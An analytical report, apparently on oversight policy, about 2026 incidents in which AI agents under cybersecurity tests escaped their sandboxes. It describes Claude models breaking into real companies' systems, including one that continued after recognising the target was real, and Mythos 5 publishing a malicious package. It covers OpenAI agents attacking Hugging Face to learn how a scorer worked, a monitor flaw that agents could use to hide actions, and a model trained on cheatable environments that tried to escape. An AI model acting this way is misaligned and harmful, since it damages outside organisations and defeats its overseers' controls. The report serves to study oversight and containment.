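OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching their records. By 24 July it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. In each, Anthropic's model Claude was using a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open.

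The earliest incident dated from April. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and continued even after its reasoning showed that it knew the company was real. Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. A research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

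Other developers and testers had similar problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, a round-up in The National CIO Review, adds that the Chinese model Kimi K3 used a leak in its sandbox to reach the software site GitHub.

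Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually it only reviewed a sample of transcripts automatically afterwards. A random sample of 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. Trying to open a connection from the test machine before the first run would have been quicker and far more reliable, so an examiner who spent an hour on that check could easily have done better than one who spent weeks reading transcripts.

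### What reviewers had looked at before July

These incidents suggest that reviewers examined how well models could attack computers but paid little attention to whether the tests were safe. Anthropic began testing Claude's cybersecurity skills in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges, and added more tests as new ones came out and models improved. Meanwhile, it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security drive that began in April 2026 improved many of its internal systems, but Anthropic says that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outsiders.

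Independent testers often started too late to see how developers ran their own tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo gains from this argument because it has been preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, but what happened at OpenAI supports the argument. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

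Irregular's role complicates the case for more outside testing. Developers use such firms partly because they bring independent judgement and more varied tests. But each new testing partner adds another environment that somebody must check, and models usually run there with fewer safeguards. A regulator that demanded more capability tests without checking whether they were properly contained could cause more incidents.

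Outsiders had examined the risks of AI companies' internal use of their models, and had warned about agents inside these companies two months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered harm from internal as well as external use of Claude. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise in which METR attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents. It also lists a *Frontier Risk Report* from 19 May, which, according to The Decoder, documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

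Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had also used its models to look for weaknesses in its internal sandboxes. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. This review was mainly about what models learned, but that also affects containment. When Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model tried to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

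Some legal duties already applied, including California's quarterly reporting requirement on internal use and the EU code's provisions on sandboxes, but developers can't report leaks they don't know about.

The original suspicion is therefore too broad, because reviewers had begun to examine internal use and both companies had monitored their coding agents. Test and training runs got less attention, and third-party test environments seem to have got the least. As of June 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap listed the company's four main areas as security, safeguards, alignment and policy, with no separate heading for containment. The alignment goal of keeping models from causing harm on their own would cover these incidents, but an engineer could work hard towards that goal without checking a testing partner's network.

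### Would a deep review have found the flaws?

A competent reviewer would probably have found the open connection at Irregular if they had known to check Irregular's network. Anthropic says that careful checks of internet access before the tests would have helped, and it found signs of the problem on the first day it searched. But by then it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. A reviewer in May might have checked only Anthropic's own network.

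OpenAI's case is harder. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the server software, which a reviewer might well have missed too. The warning signs were easier to find, and a reviewer who asked in June for every recent case of unauthorised internet access might have learned about the one on 26 May. But OpenAI's staff investigated the alert on 27 June and still let the test continue, a failure to act similar to those at Silicon Valley Bank. In July the staff did act by rebuilding the server, but agents were back online two days later.

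OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident early, because OpenAI expanded it after learning what went wrong in this one.

METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system provides better evidence. Each organization sent one researcher, and the review ran from 21 July to 11 August, covering the system as it existed up to 21 July. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The pilot shows that outsiders with deep access can find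 serious flaws in monitoring within three weeks, but not that they would have found the flaws in the software server.

METR's investigation of the attack also left open whether staff should have stopped the tests in June. OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own investigation process and its planned repairs from METR's review, so nobody outside the company has published an answer. METR's three researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

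METR's review, though limited, added to OpenAI's account. OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The difference matters to a developer deciding what to fix, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

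METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It admits that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Which changes came before official pressure

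| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
| 19–25 July | OpenAI | Stopped the cybersecurity test, then all training and use of the main model involved |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Stopped all cybersecurity tests |
| By 26 August | OpenAI | Extended monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests of its frontier models |
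| By 31 August | Anthropic | Resumed cybersecurity tests under new rules, after pausing riskier training environments for several weeks |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announced that METR staff had started work with employee-like access |
| 16 November | OpenAI | Signed agreements with four outside assessors |

Anthropic dates its move of 150 engineers to April, before anyone had discovered the incidents, and says most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the response to the incidents. If Anthropic's date is right, the largest known movement of staff is not evidence that attention shifted because of the incidents. The move was also aimed mostly at Anthropic's own systems, so it did not prevent the failure at Irregular.

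Both companies stopped tests in July, before reports that European officials were considering a formal follow-up and about a month before the EU sent its first binding requests. Officials may have contacted them privately before then. But Anthropic says it began looking for the same kind of problem because OpenAI had disclosed its breach two days earlier. This fits the evidence from workplace safety, where publicity about one employer led others to improve.

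Some of the new measures directly address what went wrong. Anthropic now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to close the internet connection by default and verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the tasks are solvable and monitor each run live. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the June test if the system had classed the alert as severe.

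Official pressure on the companies had grown by the time they gave evaluators access. Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges on 12 September, after the EU's requests, and signed the White House accord later that month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on that claim. The lawsuit is unlikely to have caused the agreements, since OpenAI was already finalising contracts with assessors in October, but the White House accord probably contributed to them. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the accord.

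### What the embedded evaluators will examine

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter published on 18 September. They want embedded evaluators to examine serious incidents and developers' training, oversight and operational practices as well as the models. They also want evaluators to control their own reports and take no payment that depends on the findings.

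Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will see nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk team sees, except user data, legal matters and model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can request redactions only in categories defined in advance. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

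OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo Research can speak to and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones isn't neutral, because its parent company is suing OpenAI. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concludes that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access, though he welcomes them and considers all four assessors credible.

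The subjects of the four assessments matter as much as the access:

| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire, an AI research lab | Unwanted behaviour that appears during training |

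None of the four tasks is mainly about sealing test environments. Scrutiny has moved towards alignment and monitoring, which is reasonable because monitoring can catch an escape through an unknown flaw. METR's work on monitoring may also reveal weak containment. But an assessor could complete any of these tasks without checking whether a testing partner had left a connection open. OpenAI says this is the first phase, so it could still add a practical test of containment, which would take far less time than Apollo's planned four months.

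### Whether other safety work lost staff

It is unknown whether OpenAI or Anthropic took people away from other safety work, because neither has published staff numbers for each practice before and after the incidents. Anthropic says the engineers it moved in April came from product teams, and that some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Those moves seem to be a gain for safety as a whole, but Anthropic also says the security drive took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. It doesn't say which research. OpenAI says its July response involved the whole company. Its researchers reviewed millions of past runs for signs of misalignment, and some of those researchers would presumably have been doing other safety work instead.

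Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had resumed them by 31 August, so for up to 39 days it learned less about what its unreleased models could do. Stopping was surely right while the environments might still be open. A regulator that orders a similar pause should expect capability testing to be weaker during it, and could ask the developer to delay releases by the length of the pause.

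The incidents also took up the time of outside evaluators, who are few. If Brundage and colleagues' estimate of METR's size still holds, the six people METR now has working at Anthropic are between 12% and 29% of its staff. METR has also promised OpenAI two assessments. Developers that have had no public incident may now find it harder to get METR's time.
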